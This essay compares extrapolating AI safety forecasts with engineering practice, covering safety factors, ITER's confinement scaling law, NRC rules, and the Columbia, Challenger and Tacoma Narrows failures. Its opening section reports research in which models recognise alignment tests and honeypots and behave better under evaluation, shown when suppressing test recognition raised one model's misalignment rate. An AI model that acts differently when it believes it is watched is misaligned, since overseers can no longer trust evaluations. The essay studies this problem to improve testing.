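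Models do seem to be getting better at recognising alignment tests. In work for METR, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026, *Measuring alignment eval tells*) had AI agents explore 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the environment looked fake or because the task was a honeypot, a planted opportunity to misbehave. A model that can tell them apart could do its best on capability tests and change its behaviour only on alignment tests, so accurate forecasts of its capability would give no reason to trust forecasts of its behaviour.

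The increase is too uneven to correct for with a simple curve. Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, used the published stages of Olmo's training to see when the model began to state that it might be in a test. It did so about 1 per cent of the time during pretraining. The rate rose during supervised fine-tuning, fell sharply during a stage in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and rose again during RL. A forecast based on any one stage would have been wrong about the next. They also report that about three extra weeks of RL, with everything else the same, roughly doubled the rate between two versions of the model.

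Counting such statements also misses some cases. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that in about 5 per cent of sampled RL episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of taking a grader into account, although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one.

Results from Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Claude model, show how much a model's ability to recognise tests can distort its scores. The model had a misalignment rate of 0 per cent on Anthropic's existing tests, which looked like a great improvement on its predecessors. When researchers partly suppressed the internal pattern associated with recognising tests, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The rate in actual use could be higher or lower, because the suppression was incomplete and may have disturbed other behaviour. Extrapolating from the published scores would not have revealed the problem.

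More realistic tests can help. In one set of simulated coding sessions, several leading 2025 models, including Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, did little better than chance at telling the simulations from real use. METR's later results suggest that testers will have to check whether each new model can tell the difference before adding its score to an existing trend.

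## How do engineers use fitted laws safely?

Engineers can rely on a fitted law when they know roughly how wrong it may be and leave enough margin to cover the error. To predict the strength of a batch of concrete or the working life of a steel bracket, they break samples, fit a curve to the results and design well below it, rather than calculating from the forces between atoms. This works best when the samples closely resemble the finished structure. AI developers usually lack that advantage, because the next model is larger than anything they have tested.

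### From a safety factor to a probability

The simplest measure of margin is the factor of safety, which is a structure's strength divided by its load. If a steel rod breaks at 200 kilonewtons on average and carries 100 on average, its factor of safety is 2. Building codes and other standards often set a minimum factor, but we can't calculate how likely the rod is to break from the factor alone.

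For that, we also need to know how much strength and load vary. Suppose the strength has a standard deviation of 20 and the load has one of 15. The rod breaks when the load exceeds the strength, so what matters is the difference between them, which averages 100. If the two are independent, the standard deviation of the difference is √(20² + 15²) = 25. Dividing the average difference by its standard deviation gives the reliability index:

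$$\beta=\frac{\mu_{\text{strength}}-\mu_{\text{load}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{strength}}^2+\sigma_{\text{load}}^2}}=\frac{100}{25}=4$$

If strength and load both follow a normal distribution, the rod breaks only when strength minus load falls at least four standard deviations below its average. The probability is about 3 in 100,000.

If the load's standard deviation is 30 instead of 15, the factor of safety is still 2, but the index falls to 2.8 and the probability of failure rises to about 28 in 10,000, roughly ninety times higher. An engineer who knew only the averages would see no difference between the two rods.

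The calculation also assumes that we know the shapes of the distributions, including their far tails. Engineers often use a Gumbel distribution for extremes such as the strongest wind of the year. If the load follows one, with the original averages and standard deviations unchanged, the probability of failure is about 5 in 10,000, some fifteen times the first answer. A dozen measurements of the load might not be enough to tell the two shapes apart.

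We also have to know how the rod will fail. The calculation covers a sound rod that snaps under a steady pull, but not one that rusts or whose bolt gives way. Engineers learn about such failures from inspections, tests to destruction and long experience with similar structures. Aircraft designers can use a safety factor of only about 1.5 partly because they test and inspect so much.

The same reasoning applies to the developer in the first section, who predicted that a model would comply with 2 per cent of malicious requests and set the limit at 5 per cent. If the forecast's error has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the index is 3 and the chance of exceeding the limit is about 0.1 per cent. If the standard deviation is 3 points, the chance is 16 per cent. The developer can't learn which standard deviation is right from the fit to eight small models. To estimate it, the developer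 needs a record of past forecasts made at a similar distance from the data, and even that record may not apply if the training method changes.

### Where theory needs a fit

Engineers often combine a derived law with a fitted one. A slender column under a heavy load bends sideways and collapses, which engineers call buckling, and Leonhard Euler worked out the load at which this happens in 1744. Suppose a column of length *L* bows sideways by a small distance *y*. The load *P* bends it further with a moment *Py*, and the column's stiffness resists. The two balance when

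$$EI\,\frac{d^2y}{dx^2}=-Py$$

where *x* is the distance along the column, *E* is the stiffness of the material and *I* describes how well the shape of the cross-section resists bending. The solution is a sine wave. If the ends can rotate but not move sideways, half a wave must fit exactly into the length of the column, which gives

$$P_E=\frac{\pi^2EI}{L^2}$$

Euler's buckling formula doesn't include the strength of the material, because a slender column buckles long before its material gives way. The formula predicts an enormous capacity for a short column, but the material crushes before the load gets that high.

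The Rankine–Gordon formula, from the nineteenth century, covers both cases by combining Euler's load with the crushing load *P<sub>C</sub>*:

$$\frac{1}{P}=\frac{1}{P_C}+\frac{1}{P_E}$$

The result is close to the crushing load for a short column, where 1/*P<sub>E</sub>* is tiny, and close to Euler's load for a slender one. The table gives failure stresses in megapascals (MPa) for a typical structural steel that yields at 250 MPa. Slenderness is the column's length divided by a measure of the width of its cross-section.

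| Slenderness | Euler | Crushing | Rankine–Gordon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4,935 | 250 | 238 |
| 40 | 1,234 | 250 | 208 |
| 90 | 244 | 250 | 123 |
| 200 | 49 | 250 | 41 |

The sum of reciprocals is a convenient curve that behaves correctly at both ends of its range, but it wasn't derived from the mechanics of a column. Engineers adjust it with a constant from tests. In the middle range it gives a value below both limits, and real columns are weaker than either limit there because they are never perfectly straight and the load is never perfectly central. Current European rules for steel use a more detailed formula that starts with a slightly bent column, but the size of the bend still comes from tests.

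An engineer can also calculate where Euler's theory stops applying before any column fails. The theory assumes that the steel springs back when the load is removed, which is no longer true once the stress reaches 250 megapascals. For this steel, that happens at a slenderness of about 89. A developer who extends a curve of model behaviour usually has no such boundary to check.

### Making a small test stand for a large structure

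Engineers can sometimes avoid extrapolating in size by using dimensional analysis. A physical law can't depend on whether we measure in feet or metres, so we can always rewrite it in terms of dimensionless numbers, in which the units cancel. For flow in a long, smooth pipe, the only independent dimensionless number is the Reynolds number, because the four quantities it combines involve three basic units (mass, length and time). If a narrow pipe and a wide one have the same Reynolds number, the flow in them follows the same pattern, which engineers call similarity. The wide pipe may be far larger than any pipe tested while its Reynolds number is well within the tested range.

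Similarity is harder to achieve when several processes matter. In the 1870s William Froude towed model hulls through a tank to predict the drag on ships. The waves a hull makes depend on its speed divided by √(*gL*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *L* is the hull's length. To match a ship travelling at 10 metres per second, a 1/25 scale model must move at 2 metres per second. But friction depends on the Reynolds number, and the model would have to move at 250 metres per second to match the ship's Reynolds number in the same water.

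Froude could match only the waves between model and ship, so he handled friction separately. He towed flat planks, fitted a law to their friction, and used it to estimate the model's friction, which he subtracted from its total drag. He then multiplied the remainder by 25³, or 15,625, to get the ship's wave drag, and added the friction his fitted law predicted for the full-sized hull. Similarity justified scaling up the wave drag, so he needed the fitted law only for friction.

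AI researchers have no accepted set of dimensionless numbers that would make a small language model a true scale model of a large one. They can keep the design and training text the same, but they don't know which other quantities would have to match for the two models to misbehave at the same rate.

### The law behind ITER

The closest parallel to AI scaling comes from nuclear fusion. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas of charged particles, at temperatures high enough for atomic nuclei to fuse. Its performance depends on the energy confinement time, which is the heat stored in the plasma divided by the power needed to maintain it. Turbulence carries the heat out, and in the 1990s physicists could not calculate its effect reliably. They pooled measurements from many smaller tokamaks instead and fitted a power law called IPB98(y,2):

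$$\tau=0.0562\;I^{0.93}B^{0.15}n^{0.41}P^{-0.69}R^{1.97}\kappa^{0.78}\epsilon^{0.58}M^{0.19}$$

Here τ is the confinement time in seconds, *I* the electric current in the plasma in millions of amperes, *B* the magnetic field in teslas, *n* the density in units of 10<sup>19</sup> electrons per cubic metre, and *P* the escaping heat in megawatts. *R* is the radius of the ring in metres, κ and ε describe its shape, and *M* is the average atomic mass of the fuel.

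A design summary from EFDA, the European fusion programme, lists this law among the physics design rules for ITER, a tokamak under construction in France. ITER's ring has a radius of 6.2 metres, about twice that of JET, the largest machine in the data. *First Analysis of the Updated ITPA Global H-Mode Confinement Database*, by Verdoolaege, Kaye and colleagues, gives the law's prediction for ITER as 3.62 seconds.

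Physicists chose the fitted law after considering models that calculated heat loss from more basic physics. Campbell's *ITER Physics Basis and Physics Rules* describes tests of 11 such models. Each did well in particular circumstances, but none was accurate enough to be the main basis for the design. The fitted law's advantage was that the data already included every process affecting confinement, whether or not anyone understood it. But Campbell also recognised that the core and edge of the plasma might scale differently, that most of the data came from well inside the operating limits, and that the law might omit an important variable.

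Such an omission had affected an earlier project, T-20, a tokamak that Soviet physicists planned in 1975 (Kardaun, 2017, *Reflections on plasma confinement and operational boundaries*). They assumed a confinement time of 2 seconds. Laws fitted later give only 0.5 to 0.8 seconds at 50 megawatts, because strong heating makes confinement worse, which nobody knew in 1975.

For ITER, *Advanced scenarios for ITER operation* gives a similar prediction of 3.7 seconds, with a 95 per cent interval of plus or minus 28 per cent, or about 2.7 to 4.7 seconds. The interval depends on which curves one considers. Campbell uses a closely related law for an earlier, larger ITER design and reports an interval of 4.4 to 6.8 seconds if the true relationship is a power law, and 3.5 to 8.0 seconds if it may have another shape.

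Verdoolaege and colleagues later added data from machines with metal walls, which are closer to what a reactor would need, and fitted the power law again:

| Data | Predicted confinement time for ITER |
|---|---|
| Original law | 3.6 seconds |
| 18 machines | 2.7 to 2.9 seconds |
| 8 machines, selected to resemble ITER | 2.5 to 3.0 seconds |
| 5 machines, selected more strictly | 3.5 seconds with one fitting method |

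The new fits had 95 per cent intervals of at most 0.2 seconds either way, but the choice of data moved the prediction by up to a second. Verdoolaege and colleagues warn that realistic intervals are probably wider. The original margin of 28 per cent looks about right, since only the lowest of the new predictions fall slightly outside it.

The exponents changed more than the predictions. In one fit to the eight machines, the exponent for the ring's radius fell from 1.97 to 1.2, while the exponent for current rose from 0.93 to 1.3. Larger tokamaks usually carry more current, so the data can't cleanly separate the two effects. For a new machine with twice the radius and five times the current, the old exponents give 17.5 times the confinement time and the new ones give 18.6 times. If only the radius doubles, the old exponents give 3.9 times and the new ones 2.3 times. So a fitted law can be reliable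 for machines that follow the usual pattern but misleading for one that doesn't.

AI developers face the same difficulty if their larger models always have more data, newer methods and more safety training. They can't tell from the trend what would happen if only one of these changed.

In 2021, *The updated ITPA global H-mode confinement database*, by Verdoolaege, Kaye and colleagues, confirmed the weaker dependence on size. In *Energy Confinement Scaling with Machine Size*, Hall, Verdoolaege and Zhang have since tried to trace it to particular parts of the new data.

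A more flexible curve doesn't solve the problem. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Power-law-anchored residual learning for H-mode energy confinement time in tokamaks*, trained neural networks on the same international database. The networks beat the power law within the range of the data, but some became erratic outside it. Results improved when the researchers fixed a power law first and trained the network only on the remaining error. They also cite a small tokamak, ST40, in which confinement rose steeply with the magnetic field up to 0.8 teslas and then hardly at all, so no single exponent can describe both ranges.

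### Checking the fit against physics

The law has had two kinds of independent check, the first based on similarity. Theory suggests that the turbulence depends on a few dimensionless numbers, and existing tokamaks can match ITER's expected values for all the main ones except the size of the particles' spiral orbits relative to the machine. Experiments at JET and at DIII-D, an American tokamak, varied that number while holding the others fixed, and Campbell reports that confinement changed as the fitted law implied. The law also implied that confinement worsens as plasma pressure rises, but the experiments found no such effect over much of the range.

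The second check is direct simulation, which has become practical as computers have improved. In *Prediction of Performance and Turbulence in ITER Burning Plasmas* (2024), Howard, Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues solved the equations for turbulence at five distances from the plasma's centre. They adjusted temperature and density until the heat flowing out matched the heat going in, which took 14 rounds, or 70 large simulations.

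The simulation gave a confinement time of 2.22 seconds, 11 per cent below the fitted law's value for the same plasma and within the law's usual scatter of about 15 per cent. The law gives about 2.5 seconds here, instead of 3.6, because the simulation includes more heating power. The simulated plasma produced 9.4 times as much fusion power as the external heating supplied, close to ITER's goal of 10.

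This agreement is good evidence for the law because the simulation did not use the fitted exponents. But the simulation wasn't derived entirely from basic physics, because Howard and colleagues used another model to set the conditions near the plasma's edge, which strongly influence the result.

The simulation also differed from the fitted law on how much heavier fuel improves confinement. It gave a confinement time of 2.15 seconds for ordinary hydrogen. From that value, the law would predict about 2.6 seconds for the deuterium and tritium mixture that ITER will burn, but the simulation gave only 2.22. So the law's overall prediction can be nearly right even if one of its exponents is wrong.

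Simulations can also explore conditions that the fitted law leaves out. Di Siena, Bourdelle and colleagues (2025), in *First global gyrokinetic profile predictions of ITER burning plasma*, simulated most of the plasma's core at once and predicted a power gain of 12.2. They then kept the temperature and density the same but changed how the magnetic field twists in the core, to represent conditions just after a common instability. The flow of heat rose about a hundredfold for ions and about a thousandfold for electrons.

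A real plasma would cool before it could sustain such losses, so confinement would not fall nearly that much. Di Siena and colleagues still expect substantially less fusion power in these conditions. The law's eight variables do not include the twist of the field in the core, so no one could have used the law to predict the change. Both simulations are also predictions, since ITER won't burn deuterium and tritium until the 2030s.

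If the confinement law proves too optimistic, ITER will produce less power than its designers hoped, but this would not be dangerous. The designers were more cautious about forces that could damage the machine. When a plasma collapses suddenly, some of its current can flow through the surrounding vessel and push on it. Campbell reports that physicists understood the basic cause but could not calculate the size of these currents, so the designers again relied on data from smaller machines. They set one design value for a typical collapse and another, 50 per cent higher, for the worst case. There were signs that the currents would be relatively smaller in larger machines, but the designers did not count on this.

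### When regulators accepted realistic models

Regulators also decide how much caution to require, and they can require less as knowledge improves, as US nuclear rules show. If a pipe breaks and a reactor loses its cooling water, emergency systems must keep the metal tubes around the fuel below 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,200 Celsius). From 1974, operators had to demonstrate this with calculations that used the deliberately pessimistic assumptions in Appendix K of the rules.

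By 1988, years of research had convinced the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that these calculations greatly overestimated the temperatures. Its new rule, published in the Federal Register (1988), let operators use realistic models if they estimated the uncertainty and showed a high probability of staying within the limits. The NRC considered the probability high enough if the 95th percentile of the calculated results was within the limits.

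Suppose a realistic model predicts a peak of 1,800 degrees, with normally distributed errors. If the standard deviation is 150 degrees, the 95th percentile is about 2,047 and the reactor passes. If it is 250, the 95th percentile is about 2,211 and the reactor fails. Under this rule, an operator can gain permission to run a reactor harder by learning more about the model's errors.

One commenter on the proposal saw nothing wrong with large safety margins and objected that the change was only about saving money. The NRC replied that margins exist to cover uncertainty, so it is reasonable to reduce them as the uncertainty shrinks, and that unnecessary margins use up resources that could improve safety elsewhere. This argument is sound only if the estimate of uncertainty is reliable. The NRC acknowledged that nobody could calculate the probability with full mathematical rigour, and some experts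 who reviewed the NRC's own method doubted that anyone could demonstrate it successfully for every stage of an accident.

The old rules also contained a fitted law that was unsafe in some conditions. The Dougall–Rohsenow correlation, an equation for how quickly hot fuel loses heat, could overestimate cooling. The NRC removed it from the list of acceptable equations but let operators keep it in models it had already approved, because the other pessimistic assumptions more than made up for the error. An operator who revised such a model and lowered its predicted temperature by 50 degrees or more could no longer use the correlation where it was unsafe, because the remaining pessimistic assumptions might no longer have made up for the error.

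The reporting rules also cover errors that cancel each other out. If corrections to a model change the predicted temperature by more than 50 degrees in total, the operator must tell the NRC within 30 days. The total ignores the direction of each change, so an increase of 40 degrees and a decrease of 40 count as 80. Two large mistakes are a reason to doubt the model even when they cancel.

The NRC also acted before all the full-scale experiments were done. It had extensive results from small test vessels and one full-scale test, which showed more margin than the small vessels had suggested. It required operators to include any remaining uncertainty about scale in their analysis. The NRC expects operators to justify using a model at each plant, even if the model is in its guide to realistic calculations. Appendix K was still part of the federal code in August 2026, according to eCFR's *Appendix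 K to Part 50*, so operators who don't want to estimate the uncertainty can still use its pessimistic calculation.

### What testing alone can't show

All of these methods need some knowledge beyond a count of successes and failures. Without it, an engineer has to rely on the calculation from the first section, which statisticians call the rule of three. If *n* trials produce no failures, the engineer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. This limit rises to about 4.7/*n* after one failure in *n* trials, and to about 6.3/*n* after two.

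In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli applied this kind of reasoning to computers that control aircraft. Their target was one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that exactly meets this target fails about once in 10 billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

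They then asked whether a fitted law could shorten the wait. Programmers usually test software until it fails, fix the fault and test again. A reliability growth model is a curve fitted to the failure rate as it falls. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent with one fault removed to 0.08 per cent with six removed. On a logarithmic scale, the points lay close enough to a straight line for researchers to fit one.

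A flight computer that handles ten inputs a second would need a failure rate of about 3 in 10<sup>15</sup> per input. Butler and Finelli extended the line and calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach that rate, and that finding the last fault would take about 340,000 years of testing. Across the experiment's six programs, the testing time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These figures assume that the line stays straight across eleven orders of magnitude, which nobody could check. A developer who patches a model's failures and plots the falling rate would face the same problem.

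Backup systems don't avoid this problem either. Two programs that each fail once in 100,000 uses would fail together once in 10 billion if their failures were independent. If 1 per cent of the failures have a shared cause, the programs would fail together about once in 10 million uses. Butler and Finelli point out that testers can't confirm independence at such low rates without the same impossible amount of testing.

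Their argument is about extremely low failure rates in systems that run continuously. They calculate that if a system handles one input a day and a tester can check each input in a tenth of a second, the test would take only 1.3 years. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) also argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

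Language models are easier to test in one respect, because a developer can run short conversations in parallel, and three million of them is feasible. But three million day-long agent tasks would need more than 8,000 years of agent time, or about 300 days with 10,000 agents running at once. Someone also has to judge whether each result is acceptable. And the rule of three applies only if the trials resemble real use, which is doubtful when a model can recognise a test.

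*Design for Validation*, by Johnson and Butler, proposes a way around the limit. Engineers should design a complex system so that they can prove the critical parts correct and use a simple model to describe how the rest might fail, rather than build the system first and then try to measure its reliability. For an AI agent that makes payments, this could mean adding a small separate program that blocks any transfer above a fixed amount. Engineers could then prove that the program enforces this cap without predicting what the agent will try to do.

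## What went wrong when engineers extrapolated beyond their data?

NASA lost two space shuttles after engineers and managers relied on fitted laws and past results outside the conditions that had produced them. Washington State lost a new bridge to a force that its designers' theory left out. In all three cases, people saw warning signs and found reasons to think them harmless.

### Columbia and the Crater equation

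On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam fell from its fuel tank and struck its left wing. To estimate the damage, engineers at the contractor Boeing used an equation called Crater, which gives the depth to which debris penetrates the tiles that protected the shuttle from the heat of re-entry. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives the equation as

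$$p=\frac{0.0195\,(L/d)^{0.45}\,d\,\rho_P^{0.27}\,(V-V^*)^{2/3}}{S_T^{1/4}\,\rho_T^{1/6}}$$

Here *p* is the depth, *L* and *d* are the length and diameter of the debris, ρ<sub>*P*</sub> is its density, and *V* is the part of its speed directed straight into the tile. *V*\* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and *S<sub>T</sub>* and ρ<sub>*T*</sub> are the tile's strength and density. Engineers developed the original version of the equation in 1966 for tiny meteoroids hitting Apollo spacecraft and adapted it to the shuttle between 1979 and 1985.

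Engineers checked Crater, a fitted law for predicting damage to shuttle tiles, by hitting single tiles with small pieces of ice and foam. No test piece was larger than 3 cubic inches, because nobody believed that bigger debris could hit the shuttle. Within these limits, Crater predicted deeper damage than the tests produced, so engineers regarded it as conservative.

| | Range for Crater | Columbia's foam |
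|---|---|---|
| Volume (cubic inches) | up to 3 | 1,200 |
| Diameter (inches) | 0.4 to 2 | 6 |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density (pounds per cubic foot) | 1 to 3 | 2.4 |
| Speed (feet per second) | up to 810 | about 700 |

The foam's speed, density and proportions were within the range of the test data, but its volume was 400 times that of the largest test piece (engineers at the time believed it was 640 times). For debris of a fixed shape, the equation makes depth proportional to diameter. It predicts that Columbia's foam would go about 11 times deeper than a test cylinder 3/8 of an inch wide and 3 inches long at the same speed and density. No experiment had shown whether depth grows this way.

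Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath. The engineers discounted this because the equation had overestimated the damage from small pieces, and because it did not account for a denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. The layer was real, but the overestimates came from tests with pieces of 3 cubic inches, and the equation may err in either direction for a piece of 1,200 cubic inches.

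Panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a heat-resistant composite, covered the wing's front edge. The engineers assessed these panels with a similar equation, based on tests in 1984 with ice cylinders 0.875 inches wide and 3.75 inches long. It implied that debris would break through at any angle above 15 degrees, and in one of the team's scenarios the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees. The engineers still judged that the panel would survive, because foam is less dense than ice.

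Low density was a poor reason to expect less damage from the foam, because the foam was so much heavier than the ice. An ice cylinder of that size weighs about 34 grams. The piece of foam that investigators later fired at a panel weighed 760 grams, according to Warwick, so it would carry about 22 times as much energy at the same speed. Energy alone doesn't determine whether a panel breaks, since foam also crushes and spreads its force.

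Some of the engineers were uneasy. The one who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had reservations about using it here. Boeing had just moved responsibility for the equation from a more experienced office in California, and nobody consulted that office. The team's slide on the test data had a title about "conservatism" and mentioned only at the bottom that the foam was far larger than the test pieces. The team's 40-minute briefing became a three-minute item at the main management meeting.

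Engineers had also asked for military images of the wing, but a manager cancelled the request. The team then had to show a "mandatory" need for the images, which was hard to do without having them.

Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing its crew of seven. In a test that July, foam punched a hole 16 inches across in a wing panel, which surprised even the testers. The Board concluded that the foam had breached the wing's front edge. According to Spaceflight Now, the Board also found that NASA's tools for evaluating such damage, including Crater, were inadequate. The Board gave organisational causes as much weight as the physical cause, and criticised managers for expecting engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe instead of demanding proof that it was safe.

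More detailed computer models of impacts already existed, but Boeing and NASA had not approved them because checking them against experiments would take time. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume II* (2003) includes a detailed model that the Southwest Research Institute built after the accident to simulate foam hitting the shuttle.

### Challenger and the cold seals

On 28 January 1986, hot gas leaked through a joint in one of Challenger's booster rockets, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joint. Their designers had not expected hot gas to touch them, but it eroded one on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, and damaged others on many later flights. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA and its contractor, Morton Thiokol, responded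 by increasing the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

They justified this partly with a model of erosion. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the Commission's report, describes the model. The modellers used reasonable physics to calculate the heat that a gas jet would deliver to the ring. They then assumed that the depth of rubber lost rose as the 0.58 power of the heat, because data on a similar material suggested a straight line on logarithmic axes. Some of the data points were twice the fitted value and others were half.

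Thiokol calculated that erosion could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring, and showed in the laboratory that a ring missing 0.095 inches would still seal. That left a margin of about 5 per cent, but scatter of a factor of two would allow erosion of 0.18 inches. Later tests raised the tolerable loss to 0.125 inches, which was still too little to cover the scatter.

The calculation also assumed that the ring had already sealed the joint, so that gas could erode only its exposed surface. On a flight in April 1985, a ring in a nozzle joint never sealed, a regime the model did not cover. Hot gas flowed around the ring and eroded 0.171 inches of it, nearly twice the supposed maximum.

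Temperature affects whether an O-ring seals. Pressure inside the rocket bends the joint open at ignition, and the rubber has to spring back fast enough to fill the gap. In 1985 Thiokol squeezed O-rings between metal plates, then moved the plates apart to imitate the joint. At 100°F (38°C) the rubber stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it still hadn't regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. In the rocket, the backup ring had little chance of sealing after the first third of a second.

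In all earlier shuttle launches, the joints had been at 53 to 81°F. At Challenger's last launch, they were at 31°F. Engineers and managers discussed the cold the night before, but they compared only the flights with seal damage, which showed no clear trend. According to *Case study*, a statistics text on the disaster, they left out the other flights because they thought these gave no information about the effect of temperature.

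Simonoff (1999) lists all 23 launches before the Challenger disaster with known results. Seals in the field joints, the type of joint that failed on Challenger, were damaged on all four launches at 63°F or below and on three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven launches with damage would include all four of the coldest would be about 1 in 250.

The pressure used in leak tests had varied as well as the temperature. NASA had raised the air pressure it used to test the joints, and this blew holes in the protective putty that let jets of hot gas reach the rings. All four cold launches came after that change, and the Commission's records show field-joint damage on all of them. But the records show such damage on only two of the 11 warmer launches after the change, so the higher pressure can't explain the whole pattern. There was also some evidence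 against a temperature effect, since three ground firings at 40 to 49°F had left the seals undamaged.

A logistic curve fitted to Simonoff's data gives each of the six main field-joint rings a 5 per cent chance of damage at 70°F, 26 per cent at 53°F and 82 per cent at 31°F. The 82 per cent figure is very uncertain. Even at 36°F, five degrees warmer, Jackson calculates a 95 per cent interval of 13 to 97 per cent, and this assumes that the logistic shape holds. *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data* (Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz, 2008) calls the extrapolation enormous. The earlier launches covered a range of 28 degrees, and Challenger launched at 22 degrees below the coldest of them.

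Because damage to a ring doesn't always cause a disaster, the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley combined the temperature curve with an assessment of how damage could lead to catastrophic failure. In 1989 they put the probability of such a failure at at least 13 per cent at 31°F and at least 2 per cent at 60°F. To reflect their uncertainty, they also gave a range for the risk at 31°F, with a mean of at least 16 per cent. These estimates were too rough to support a claim that any launch was safe, but they were still a good reason to wait for warmer weather.

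Officials who decided to fly Challenger were reassured by the damage on the coldest earlier flight. The erosion had reached a third of the O-ring's radius, and in an experiment a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one radius. They called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that a safety factor is meant to cover unexpected loads and hidden flaws. If a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the design has failed and there is no safety factor. The rings weren't designed to erode, and because nobody understood why the erosion varied, they couldn't rule out erosion three times as deep on the next flight.

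In July 1985, NASA's booster project manager made the damage to the nozzle seals a formal "launch constraint", then waived it for every later flight. That same month, Thiokol's Roger Boisjoly warned that a similar failure in a field joint could kill the crew. The Commission traced the accident to a faulty joint design that NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise, then failed to fix and finally treated as an acceptable risk. It also concluded from the full record that seal damage was almost certain below 65°F.

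### Tacoma Narrows and the missing force

The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge used a derived theory. Deflection theory, which the engineer Josef Melan published in 1888, describes how a suspension bridge shares a load between its cables and the girders that stiffen its deck. When the deck sags, the cables change shape and their tension helps to hold it up. Suppose one half of the span carries more than the average load and the other half less, with the difference following a sine wave of height *p*. The greatest deflection is then

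$$v=\frac{p}{EI\,k^4+H\,k^2},\qquad k=\frac{2\pi}{L}$$

where *EI* is the stiffness of the girders, *H* is the horizontal tension in the cables and *L* is the length of the span. Take a span of 850 metres, a tension of 100 million newtons and a girder stiffness of 30 billion newton-square metres. The cable term is about 60 times the girder term, so halving the stiffness of the girders increases the deflection by less than 1 per cent. According to the theory, deep girders contribute very little on a long bridge, and designers in the 1930s made them shallower to save money and steel.

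The theory had worked on earlier bridges, including longer ones. The Golden Gate Bridge, which opened in 1937, has a main span of 4,200 feet and is 90 feet wide, with open trusses 25 feet deep. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge had a main span of 2,800 feet, but its deck was only 39 feet wide and its girders were 8 feet deep. The Engineer's *This week in 1941 failure of the Tacoma Narrows bridge* notes that the bridge was also the first suspension bridge of its type with solid plate girders, which forced the wind above and below the deck.

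The Tacoma Narrows Bridge opened in July 1940. Its deck moved noticeably in the wind from the start, but engineers didn't think this motion endangered the structure. On 7 November, in a wind of about 40 miles an hour, the deck began to twist and the main span fell.

The designers had treated wind as a steady sideways push, which the bridge could resist. A simplified equation for the angle of twist, θ, includes what they left out:

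$$J\,\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2}+(c-aU)\,\frac{d\theta}{dt}+K\theta=0$$

Here *J* is the deck's rotational inertia, *c* its damping (the friction that makes vibrations die away), *K* its stiffness against twisting and *U* the wind speed. The constant *a* depends on the shape of the deck. As the deck twists, it meets the wind at a different angle, and with some shapes the resulting force pushes it further in the direction it is already moving. Once *U* is greater than *c*/*a*, the wind adds more energy than friction removes, and a small twist grows. If each twist is 6.5 per cent larger than the last, the motion doubles in 11 cycles, or about 55 seconds if each cycle lasts five seconds.

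Live Science's *The Tacoma Narrows bridge collapses forcing a complete rethink in structural engineering* describes the bridge's motion as "self-excited". Deflection theory deals with loads at rest and has no term for such motion, so the designers could have solved its equations correctly and still missed the danger.

Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff (1941) reported on the collapse to the federal government in *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*. According to the Washington State Department of Transportation's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*, they mainly blamed the bridge's excessive flexibility. They also found that the deck and solid girders had acted like an aerofoil, and that engineers understood little about aerodynamic forces.

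Their report attributed the motion in general terms to random turbulence, an explanation that later engineers found unsatisfactory. Irvine (2009) points out that random gusts are unlikely to produce a steady oscillation and considers aerodynamic instability the leading explanation. Cheruku (2018) argues that the wind at the site varied too much to have pushed in time with the bridge's natural rhythm, and so rejects simple resonance as the cause. Engineers changed their methods before they fully agreed on the cause, and they now test scale models of such bridges in wind tunnels.

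### What would have prevented the accidents?

A rule against using an equation outside its tested range would have helped most with Columbia, because without an estimate of the damage, the engineers would have had a strong reason to get pictures of it. The same rule would have stopped Challenger's launch at 31°F, but it would have allowed one at 53°F, even though hot gas had passed field-joint seals in both boosters on an earlier flight at that temperature.

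At Tacoma, the rule would have worked only if the designers had known which quantities to check. The bridge's length was well within the range of earlier bridges, but its combination of a narrow, light deck and solid girders was new, and deflection theory gave the designers no reason to think it was dangerous. Aircraft engineers had studied flutter, a similar self-reinforcing vibration in wings, since the First World War, so a better theory was within reach. Of the three cases, this one most clearly supports the need for more theory, but it also shows that a derivation covers only the forces included in it.

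The theory that mattered for Challenger was simply that cold rubber springs back slowly, and Thiokol had already measured this effect. A physical model of the impact might have improved on Crater, but Columbia's engineers had only the 16-day flight to build it, check it and persuade their managers.

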